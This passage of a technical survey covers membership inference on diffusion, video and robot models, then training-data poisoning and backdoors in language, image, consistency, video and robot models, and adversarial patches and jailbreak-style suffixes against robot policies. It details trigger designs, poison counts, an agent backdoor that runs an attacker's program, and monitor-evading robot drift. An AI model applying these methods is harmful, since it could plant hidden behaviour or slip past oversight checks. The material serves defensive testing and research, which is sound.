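| Training images | Best earlier attack, up to 30 queries | DIME, 2 queries | DIME, 31 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
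| CIFAR-100 | 19.0% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 12.9% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
| STL-10 | 80.9% | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet | 9.3% | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The second part clearly adds information. But deriving the test from the best possible denoiser doesn't prove that it is the best possible test. Do and Alabi also tuned the relative weight of the two parts on pictures they already knew to be members or non-members. The ImageNet row is less certain than the others because its non-members came from a separately collected dataset, ImageNetV2.

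DIME requires an interface that accepts a noisy picture and returns the predicted noise, which ordinary image services don't offer. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attacks fine-tuned generators with less access. The attacker chooses the prompt and the starting noise, and sees only the finished picture. The attack exploits the trace of the original image that remains even at the noisiest step of training. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, this trace is 6.8% of the image's amplitude, and the model can learn to use it.

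The attacker runs a public, pre-trained version of the model backwards on the candidate to get starting noise that carries traces of it. The attacker then gives that noise to the fine-tuned model and checks how closely the output resembles the candidate. In a preliminary test, Lian and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model backwards instead. Starting from this noise rather than random noise cut the average distance between the output and the original from 0.38 to 0.28 for members, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.51 for non-members. At its best, the attack using the public model reached an AUC of 90.46% and caught 21.80% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A service can block this attack by not letting users set the starting noise.

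### One-step distilled generators

Many one-step generators learn only from images that their teacher model made. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, trained teachers on half of each of three image datasets, then trained students only on the teachers' output. Three attacks that test one image at a time worked on the teachers but performed near chance on the students. A student would not be expected to denoise an image unusually well if it was never trained on that image. A company could therefore train a teacher on images it had no right to use, release only the student, and pass a test that checks images one at a time.

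The student's pictures as a group still resemble the teacher's training data more than they resemble other pictures of the same kind. Li and colleagues measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of pictures:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are random pictures from one set, Y and Y′ are from the other, and k measures similarity. If pictures are as similar across the sets as within them, the distance is zero.

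The auditor repeatedly draws random groups from the disputed pictures, from a reference set outside the teacher's training data, and from the student's output. The score is the share of draws in which the disputed group is closer to the output than the reference group is. A score near 0.5 suggests that the teacher was trained on none of the disputed pictures, and a score near 1 that it was trained on all of them. Detection was close to perfect when all the disputed pictures were in the training data, and about 92% accurate when 30% were. With only 600 disputed pictures, accuracy fell to 83%.

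The test can't settle a dispute over a single picture. It also requires access to the student's weights and a clean reference set from the same source as the disputed pictures. Li and colleagues got their reference sets by splitting each dataset at random. An artist would need a large body of similar work that no developer could have collected, and a reference set in a slightly different style could lead to a false accusation.

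Consistency models need separate tests. Their students usually see real training images during distillation, so testers shouldn't assume that single-image attacks fail on them.

### Video diffusion models

*VidLeaks*, by Wang and colleagues, tests a candidate video with two scores instead of comparing each of its frames with every generated frame. That comparison works poorly because most frames are unremarkable and obscure the few that the model has memorized. The attacker has only the video, so they first use a public captioning model to generate a prompt for it.

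- **Keyframe fidelity:** For each generated frame, the program finds the most similar keyframes of the candidate and averages the few highest similarities. It then averages over all the generated frames. Higher values suggest membership.
- **Stability:** The program generates several videos from the same prompt and measures how consistent each frame is with the frame before it and with the first frame. It then takes the standard deviation of that consistency across the repeats. A smaller deviation suggests membership.

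In the query-only version, the attacker has no known members or non-members for comparison and adds the two scores with roughly equal weights. The last column shows results for a "blind" classifier that looks at the candidate videos but never queries the generator.

| Model | Query-only AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Blind classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.92% | 12.60% | 68.39% |
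| Mira | 77.66% | 5.10% | 82.05% |
| InstructVideo | 97.01% | 62.28% | 75.27% |

The blind classifier should score 50% if members and non-members come from the same population. It scored higher because the non-members came from a different dataset, and on Mira it beat the query-only attack. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier trained on labelled examples, but it still makes the Mira result poor evidence of leakage. The InstructVideo result is much stronger evidence because the attack did far better than the blind classifier.

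Wang and colleagues argue that dataset differences can't explain their results, since the attack did best where those differences were smaller. This supports the claim that the models leak some membership information, but it doesn't show how much of each AUC comes from leakage. Anyone judging a membership study should look for a blind baseline, or for a random split that makes one unnecessary.

An attacker also can't get a threshold from the query-only AUC. Someone who has only one video's score can't tell whether that score is high without scores from videos the model certainly didn't train on.

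### Robot models

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a random split. They fine-tuned three VLA models on half the demonstrations in each of four simulated task sets and kept the other half as non-members. Their main attack shows the model a camera image and instruction from a demonstration and compares its movement â with the recorded movement a:

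error score = −‖â − a‖₁

On OpenVLA, this attack had an average AUC of 0.92 and identified 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate, the same rates as in the base-rate example above. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified 58%. In the example, it would then correctly flag about 58 members and wrongly flag about 10 non-members. The attack uses only the robot's visible output, yet it outperformed one that uses the probabilities of the recorded action tokens (AUC 0.81).

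A second attack covers a whole demonstration of T steps and doesn't need the recorded movements. It measures how smoothly the model's own movements follow one another:

smoothness score = −(1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ ‖âₜ − âₜ₋₁‖₂

Smoothness had an average AUC of 0.999 on OpenVLA, perhaps because the model reproduces familiar demonstrations more steadily. It was a weak signal on the other two models, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.66, while the error score worked well on all three. Peng and colleagues report that smoothness identified 97% of OpenVLA's training demonstrations at a 0.1% false positive rate. They tested only 100 demonstrations that weren't in the training data, so 0.1% here means no false positives, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

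The risk is high because developers fine-tune these models for a long time on very little data. In one set-up, OpenVLA trained for 25,000 steps with 128 samples per step, all from 216 demonstrations. Each demonstration supplied nearly 15,000 samples on average, whereas a language model may train on a web page only once. Stopping early helps only a little. After 1,000 steps, the error attack already had an AUC of 0.80, and the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks, compared with around 70% later in training.

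The attacker still needs the demonstration's camera images and its original instruction. When Peng and colleagues replaced the instruction with a generic one, an attack based on the model's confidence did about as well as random guessing on OpenVLA. The study covers only fine-tuning data, and the much larger datasets used in pre-training may leak less.

### Evidence for a court and evidence for an audit

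*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outside data owner can't use these attacks as proof. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the attack has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would probably not have flagged the item if the model hadn't trained on it. Measuring that rate directly would require versions of the same model trained without the item. The owner can't produce them because they don't know the rest of the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model.

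Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks also often flag items that closely resemble a training item but weren't in the training data. A developer accused of using someone's photograph could show a court that the attack also flags similar photographs the developer never used. The attack may correctly show that the model remembers a group of similar items without showing which of them it trained on.

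Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder kinds of evidence: "canary" data, watermarked data and extraction. A canary works because its owner chooses it at random. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one on a web page and keeps the others secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the lowest loss of all. The author has to plant the canary before a developer collects the page, so this method can't help with older work.

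These objections mostly don't apply when developers test their own models. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this use, where the model's owner both attacks the model and judges the result before release, from claims made by outsiders. The owner knows the training set, can hold back a random sample and can measure the false-positive rate directly. A high score identifies data that needs better protection. A low score shows only that the attacks the owner tried didn't work, so it can't confirm, for example, that a deleted record no longer affects the model.

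### Defences and what they cost

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) limits how much any one example can change the model and adds noise to each update. It is the only defence here with a guarantee against every attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee failing. At a 1% false positive rate, ε = 1 limits any attack to about 2.7% of members. The limit rises to 55% at ε = 4, and at ε = 10 the formula gives no meaningful limit. Actual attacks caught far fewer members than the formula allows. On a face generator trained on 1,000 pictures, DIME caught 22.4% of members without the defence and at most 1.2% with it, even at ε = 10.

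Guo, Han and Wu (2026) found in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* that stronger DP-SGD produced worse images, and that distilling a student model from filtered synthetic images reduced leakage but also made the images substantially worse. Their method splits the training set into groups and briefly trains a model to see which groups it learns fastest at each denoising step. The main training run then leaves out some groups at each denoising step, mostly the ones learned fastest.

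Guo and colleagues' method usually gave a better balance than the alternatives, and it still helped when the attacker knew which groups each step left out. The benefit was small on Stable Diffusion 3, where the AUC of an attack using the model's gradients fell from 0.682 to 0.653. Image quality improved slightly, with the Fréchet Inception Distance falling from 31.2 to 26.5. Unlike DP-SGD, the method offers no guarantee against untried attacks.

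Changing the output is easier but less reliable. Wang and colleagues randomly varied a video generator's sampling settings, but the query-only AUC stayed almost unchanged at 82.5–84.0%. For robots, adding noise to movements or rounding them reduced leakage but sharply lowered task success, because the robot needs the same precision that the attack exploits. Randomly switching off parts of OpenVLA's network while it ran worked better. It cut the error attack's AUC from about 0.92 to 0.72, and the robot still completed 67.2% of its tasks.

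## Behaviour hidden during training

Extraction and membership inference recover information that training left in a model. Attackers can also poison a model, which means changing its training data or weights so that it does what they want. An honest developer can release a poisoned model, and anyone who builds on that model may inherit the problem.

### General poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

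Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by how much of the model's behaviour changes:

- General poisoning, which they call availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. A poisoned image generator would draw all its pictures badly.
- Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few subjects. The generator might draw a cat whenever anyone asks for a dog.
- Backdoor poisoning changes the output only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The generator would draw dogs correctly unless the prompt also contained a certain rare character.

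General poisoning is the easiest to notice, because ordinary quality tests reveal it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it in language models as the relative rise in perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts clean text:

Δ(ε) ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss varies smoothly with ε, the exponent a should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. A developer therefore can't rely on that prediction to dismiss a small amount of poison.

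A backdoored model must behave normally without the trigger and show the attacker's chosen behaviour with it. A backdoor that works in 90% of runs with the trigger is still a poor one if the model does the same thing in 60% of runs without it, because users would soon notice. Some researchers also test inputs that closely resemble the trigger, since a backdoor that responds to those is easier to find by accident.

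The attacker's goal depends on the hidden behaviour. A trigger that produces gibberish causes an availability breakdown, one that switches off refusals enables misuse, and one that makes an agent run a stranger's program violates integrity.

### How poisoned text reaches a language model

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, and strangers can write on many of the crawled pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in a comment section would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, and multiplied three estimates:

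0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The first number is the share of crawled pages with comments, the second is the chance that a comment survives conversion to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 random pages. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections, and every site accepted the comment, about 6,300 would be enough.

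Attackers can't use advertisements to plant text in training data, because crawlers don't capture the text of ads. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned documents matter?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, however large the training set.

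They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document was the start of an ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

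Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

The team measured the figure of 250 for one simple behaviour, before any later training. The documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments may not be enough. Rewriting the web text would probably remove gibberish like this anyway.

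Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger made a command-line agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. One trigger was a rare string in a document attached to the task. The other was any folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's own request without the attacker doing anything further. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

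| Model size | Company name in a folder path | Rare string in an attached document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A model that issues the command at least once in 32 tries 92.7% of the time could be issuing it in only about 8% of individual tries, so someone who ran each prompt once could easily miss the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs. On general benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with the poison and 58.3% without it, so the attack met both conditions for a backdoor.

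The wording of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, while others, written as manuals or change notes, only stated that the trigger calls for the command. At the largest size, the statements produced the 92.7% in the table, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. The statements are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical prose.

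This study doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more, because all three models saw the same amount of clean text and poison. But it shows that a complex behaviour may need far more than 250 poisoned documents. A 0.1% share of poison came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, in a single training run.

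The effect of model size is also less certain than the table suggests. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and larger models kept less of it after instruction training. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues measured a different behaviour in mostly larger models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither study supports a general rule that bigger models are easier to poison.

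### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A company that receives a suspicious fine-tuning dataset might train a small test model on it and look for odd behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where that check fails. They told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German.

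After training on 5,000 of these lists, another copy of the model never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the retrained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help link the German influence to the name by providing a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the German influence could be tied to either. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the best explanation.

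The lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights, but the contrast effect also appeared without that condition. When Qwen3-8B was trained on obsolete bird names, again paired with Michael, 8.1% of its replies to Michael were in the style of a 19th-century person. Adding current bird names paired with other users raised that share to 71.9%. An auditor therefore needs to test a dataset in the mixture the developer will use. An attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them.

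### Tying marked noise to a chosen image

A diffusion model starts from noise, so the noise itself can carry a trigger. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe two early methods, TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, that change the path the model learns to reverse. Normal training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise n. For some training examples, TrojDiff uses this instead:

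xₜ = √aₜ · y + √(1 − aₜ) · [(1 − γ) · g + γ · n]

Here y is the image the attacker wants, g is the trigger picture and γ sets how much random noise covers it. At the last step aₜ is almost zero, so only the bracketed part remains, a noisy version of the trigger picture. The denoiser learns to turn this into y while also learning to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures. TrojDiff produced the chosen image more than 99% of the time on two small-image datasets, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of normal pictures rose by only 0.20.

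BadDiffusion adds a smaller pattern, such as a pair of glasses, to the noise. A later method made the trigger look like random noise, but the attack worked less well because the trigger was also harder for the denoiser to detect.

All these methods require control over the training code, and someone has to supply the marked noise when the model runs. An outsider can't do that if an image service generates its own noise. Text triggers are more practical against such a service because anyone can type one.

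One text attack changes only the text encoder. The attacker starts with two identical copies of the encoder and trains one of them, S, to maximise

cosine(S(prompt + trigger), T(target prompt))

where T is the unchanged copy. A prompt about a man wearing glasses, with one unusual character added, then gets the embedding of a prompt about a cat wearing shoes. The denoiser is untouched, so a tester who inspects only the denoiser will find nothing wrong. Other attacks train the denoiser on pictures of cats whose captions contain the trigger and the word "dog".

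### Poisoned pictures and captions

An attacker who can't change the training code can still publish pictures for a developer to collect. Image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains may have expired. Someone who buys those domains can replace the pictures. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

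Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2023, poisons individual subjects. To make the word "dog" produce cats, it takes a photograph of a dog, x, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

D(E(x + δ), E(cat picture))

where E is an image encoder and D is the distance between two sets of features. The limit on δ keeps the picture looking like a dog to people, so the caption "a dog" still seems correct. A model that trains on it associates the word "dog" with the features of a cat. This is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor, since an ordinary prompt from any user is enough to set it off.

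Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws a subject. So few are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most subjects. They continued training an existing model, so the number could be different for a model trained from scratch on billions of pictures. The damage also spread to related words, which a tester could check for signs of poisoning.

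An attacker can also spread poison over several harmless pictures. Truong and colleagues describe an attack that aims to make a model draw a copyrighted character. Each training picture shows a different creature with only one of the character's features, such as its tail or its eyes. A prompt that lists all the features then produces something close to the character, although no single training picture copied it.

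### The shifted noise path in consistency models

Wang and Kantarcioglu adapted the marked-noise attack to models that generate in one step. In the training they used, a clean image x lies on the path

xₜ = x + t · n

With their usual settings, the poisoned path for the chosen image y is

xₜ = y + t · (g + n)

where g is the trigger. Every point on this path must map to y, so the model learns to turn shifted noise into y in a single pass.

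The trigger can itself be one fixed sample of random noise, g. The model can still recognise it because adding g to the input noise makes the two correlated. The correlation can be measured by multiplying each value of the input noise by the matching value of g and averaging the results. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the average is usually within about 0.02 of zero for ordinary noise and close to 1 for noise with the trigger added. Someone who doesn't know g can't do this calculation, and the noise looks random to them.

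On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 5%, measured as the share of training steps spent on the backdoor, was enough to plant it. At 40%, the FID of normal pictures worsened by about 20%. These rates aren't comparable with a share of documents. Wang and Kantarcioglu trained only one model at each rate and used images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, so the results are weak evidence about large generators that take prompts.

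A consistency model has no intermediate steps where a defence could look for the trigger's shift. It also outputs a finished picture instead of a noise prediction, so a defence that reconstructs the trigger from noise predictions would have to be adapted. A third defence checks whether the starting noise has an unusual distribution, but a trigger made of random noise can pass it. Adding the trigger g doubles the variance of the starting noise, which a simple check would catch, but an attacker could scale down both the noise and the trigger to hide the increase.

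Wang and Kantarcioglu argue these points from the formulas and didn't run the defences. Someone with the weights could also try a search designed for one-step models, which looks for a shift that makes many noise samples produce the same picture. This search has a few thousand values to adjust, so it could easily miss the trigger.

### Backdoors in video generators

An attacker has more places to hide the chosen content in a video. BadVideo, which Ruotong Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses details that the prompt leaves open, such as background objects. The video still matches the user's request, but a background object changes over time to convey the attacker's message. A tester who compares the video with the prompt, or checks one frame at a time, could miss the message.

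A text trigger planted in an image model could plausibly still work in a video generator built on that model, such as AnimateDiff, so a tester should try the same triggers on both.

### What can trigger a backdoor in a robot

The demonstrations that a vision-language-action model imitates often come from many sources, so an attacker can add poisoned recordings. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer can submit a poisoned dataset without ever having access to the full model. Li and colleagues, in their survey of robot safety, describe triggers of several kinds:

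| Attack | Trigger or timing | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A pattern in the camera image | It departs from its task in no particular direction |
| GoBA | An ordinary physical object in view | It pursues the attacker's goal |
| State Backdoor | The positions of the arm's joints at the start | It carries out a chosen action |
| SilentDrift | A deviation timed to fall within an action chunk | It drifts smoothly off course |

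A visual pattern is the simplest trigger to test, because a tester can edit it into recorded images. Testing for GoBA requires real or simulated objects, seen from different angles. GoBA is the easiest for an attacker to use, since leaving the right object on a table is enough. A camera check would miss State Backdoor, because its trigger is a starting position that doesn't look unusual. State Backdoor uses a search program to find starting positions that set off the chosen action, stay close to normal positions and leave other tasks unaffected.

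A robot that acts in chunks carries out a series of actions before it uses a new camera image, so a deviation that starts and ends within one chunk is over before an image can reveal it. SilentDrift makes the deviation begin and end with zero speed and zero acceleration, which keeps the movement smooth enough to pass a monitor that checks for sudden jerks. A tester can shorten the chunks and check whether the error shrinks. The monitor should also compare the arm's final position with the position the task requires.

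An attack called Clean-Action uses slight deviations and pauses that are harmless individually but add up over a long task and make it fail. The recorded action labels stay correct, so someone who reviews the demonstrations one step at a time would find little wrong.

The survey compares the success of these attacks mainly on OpenVLA and π₀ in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, so its results are limited evidence of how the attacks would work with real objects, lighting and joint sensors. These backdoors require poisoned training, unlike printed patches, which can mislead a robot whose training was not poisoned.

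### What each defence misses

Records of where data came from can exclude some attackers altogether. If the publisher of a dataset lists a cryptographic hash for each file, the developer can detect a file that someone replaced later. A hash can't reveal poison that was already there when the publisher made the list. Text from a trusted website can also be poisoned if the site accepts comments.

Filters look for training examples that differ from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that these filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. A filter would find little to flag in Hu and colleagues' technical notes or Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. If a backdoor is discovered later, poison forensics can trace it to the training examples that caused it, but by then the model has already misbehaved.

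Trigger search examines a finished model for an input change that reliably causes the same strange result. Most methods assume a fixed pattern and were designed for image classifiers, so they are poorly suited to a trigger that changes with the input or one that is a robot's starting position. Another approach is to train a second model to recognise poisoned models, but this can require thousands of example models. Without some assumption about the attack, a program can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data.

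Backdoors in language models are also hard to find because there are so many possible triggers. Suppose the trigger is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and works in 8% of tries. Trying every token once takes 100,000 runs and has an 8% chance of revealing the backdoor. Trying each token 32 times raises the chance to 93% but takes 3.2 million runs. If the trigger is a pair of tokens, there are 10 billion possibilities.

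Retraining on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch to German slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. But in Hu and colleagues' largest model, the success rate with the company name barely changed, at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third stages of clean training. Clean examples that never include the trigger may do little to change how the model responds to it.

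The first stage of clean training even made the backdoor visible, because it taught the model the format in which an agent receives tasks. Before that stage, the attack's success rate was low, so a test of the base model alone would have missed most of the danger.

### Testing a model obtained from someone else

The assessor should first identify the model's parts. A downloaded generator may combine a text encoder, an image model and later fine-tuning from three different suppliers, and any of these suppliers could have planted a backdoor. The assessor should record the source and hash of each part, and get the original base model for comparison if possible.

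Testers next try triggers that an attacker would plausibly choose. For a company, these include its own name, products, folder paths and common document templates, because the most useful trigger for an attacker is one the target will enter in normal use. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a tester doesn't need to guess the exact path. Testers need to run each prompt many times, along with a matched version that lacks the suspected trigger.

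| Model class | What to vary | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or agent | Names, paths, rare strings, document formats | Unrequested commands, lost refusals, a sudden change of language |
| Image diffusion | Unusual characters, brand names, starting noise | The same picture or substitution across many seeds |
| Consistency model | Starting noise, including fixed shifts | Many noise samples that give one picture |
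| Video diffusion | Text triggers, starting pictures | Background details that change without being requested |
| Robot model | Objects, camera patterns, starting joint positions, chunk length | Repeated drift or a switch to another task |

The assessor can check whether the test detects backdoors by having a colleague plant one in a separate copy of the model and running the same procedure on that copy. If the procedure misses the planted backdoor, a clean result on the supplier's model is weak evidence that the model has no backdoors. If the procedure finds it, a clean result lets the assessor rule out similar backdoors with some confidence, but not backdoors with a different kind of trigger.

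No test can cover every trigger, so the system around the model should limit what a hidden behaviour could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components. For example, running an agent's commands in a sandbox that can't reach unknown web addresses would stop Hu and colleagues' attack even if nobody found the trigger. A robot's physical limits also restrict what a hidden behaviour could do, but they can't stop a harmful movement that stays within them.

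## Testing whether a robot can be made to fail, freeze or obey a stranger

If nobody tampered with a robot's training, an attacker has to use the inputs that its vision-language-action (VLA) model receives while running: camera images, the user's instruction, and any objects or writing in view.

### Five results that need different tests

| Result | What the attacker looks for | What the tester counts |
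|---|---|---|
| The task fails | Input that moves the model's actions away from the correct ones | Failures beyond those that happen without the attack |
| The robot does a task the attacker chose | Input that makes the model act as if it had another instruction | Attacker's tasks completed |
| The robot stops | Input that makes a "stop" output likely under any instruction | Time without progress over a whole task |
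| The robot obeys a harmful command from its user | Wording that gets past a refusal, if the model has one | Harmful actions carried out |
| The robot obeys a stranger | Writing or another sign in the camera's view | User's tasks abandoned for the stranger's |

In NIST's terms, stopping the robot is an availability breakdown and getting it to obey a harmful command is misuse enablement. The other three are integrity violations.

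Causing any failure is the easiest of these goals, because a robot has many ways to miss a grasp and few ways to succeed. The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), which Taowen Wang and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a patch that maximises

E‖a − a′‖²

where a is the correct movement and a′ is the movement the model makes with the patch in view. The average covers recorded images from many tasks.

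Redirecting the robot takes more precision. The attacker has to minimise

D(π(o + δ, user's instruction), π(o, attacker's instruction))

Here π is the robot's policy, o is the camera image, δ is the perturbation and D measures the difference between two outputs. The user's instruction never changes, so nobody reading the command log would see anything wrong.

### How a small error grows over a task

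An image classifier makes one decision and stops. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so an early error affects every later decision. Suppose an attack adds 1 mm of error at each step, and the grasp still works if the hand is within 15 mm of the right place. If eₜ is the error after t steps, then

eₜ₊₁ = g · eₜ + 1 mm

where g is the factor by which the existing error shrinks or grows at each step.

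| How the model responds to the new camera view | g | Error after 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 10% of the error | 0.9 | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Corrects nothing | 1.0 | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| Misreads the view and adds 10% | 1.1 | 57 mm | 443 mm |

The same 1 mm error is harmless in one case but ruins the task in the other two. With chunks of 20 steps, the robot is 20 mm off before it can correct itself.

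Feedback can also hinder the attacker. As Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, a perturbation that changes the robot's path leads it to places the attacker never recorded, where the recorded target movements may no longer be right. In one scene, three other perturbations matched the target movements on recorded images better than theirs, but all three failed when the robot ran.

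The TRACO method runs the robot with the current perturbation and records where it goes. It then computes what the unmodified model would do from those places if given the attacker's instruction, and adjusts the perturbation to produce the same actions. Most of the adjustment goes to the point where progress stalls, because a better placing movement is useless if the robot never picked up the object. One scene is too few to establish a rate, but it shows that a test on still images can misjudge an attack.

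### Patches that disturb the image encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack the encoder instead of the movements. Their patch, EDPA, needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model or any knowledge of the robot's arm. It pushes the vector for each region of the image away from its normal value. It also disturbs the match between the image and the instruction, by maximising the average over all i and j of

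|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

where pᵢ is the normal vector for region i, p′ᵢ is its vector with the patch in view, and wⱼ is the vector for word j.

The patch covered about 5% of the image. These are average failure rates across the four task sets of LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark:

| Model | No patch | Patch of random noise | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
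| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The middle column shows that random noise alone nearly doubled OpenVLA's failures. Without this control, we would attribute to the attack failures that any strange object might cause. OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ also use a camera on the wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the second view helps. But the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show whether it does.

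The patches came out looking rather like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfit to arms, because an arm appears in nearly every training picture.

An attacker may not need the victim's model. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) computed seven kinds of patch on one LIBERO task set and tried them on the other three sets. OpenVLA's success rate was 10% or lower every time. A company that fine-tunes a public model on private tasks should therefore test patches made from the public version.

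### Changing the words, or the words and the picture together

The gradient search for jailbreak suffixes (GCG) normally targets an agreeable opening to the model's reply. An attacker can instead target the tokens of a chosen movement, and search for a suffix that makes the model output that movement across many camera images.

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes VLA-Fool, a set of text, image and joint attacks tested on OpenVLA in simulation. GCG suffixes led to failure in 79.2% of trials on average, and random code-like text, which takes no computation, did so in 82.3%. GCG's gradients therefore seem to have added nothing when the goal was only to make the task fail. A patch on the robot's arm caused failure every time, and a patch disguised as an object in the scene did so in 75.4% of trials.

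The joint attack changes both the instruction and the image to disturb the match between them. It uses the same formula as EDPA but also alters the word vectors. Its average failure rates were between 95.6% and 100%, but these may overstate the attack's effect because the results cover only pairs of different task sets. If the team combined one set's instructions with another set's scenes, the robot would probably have failed without any perturbation.

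VLA-Fool also gives no failure rate for the unattacked model, and ran only five trials per task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 48.1% of LIBERO's long tasks under normal conditions. The attack may therefore have caused almost none of the 50% failure rate that VLA-Fool reports for blurred spatial words on long tasks.

A text attack also assumes that the attacker can edit the instruction. Someone who can do that could often ask for a different task instead, so the threat statement should explain how a stranger's words would get into the command.

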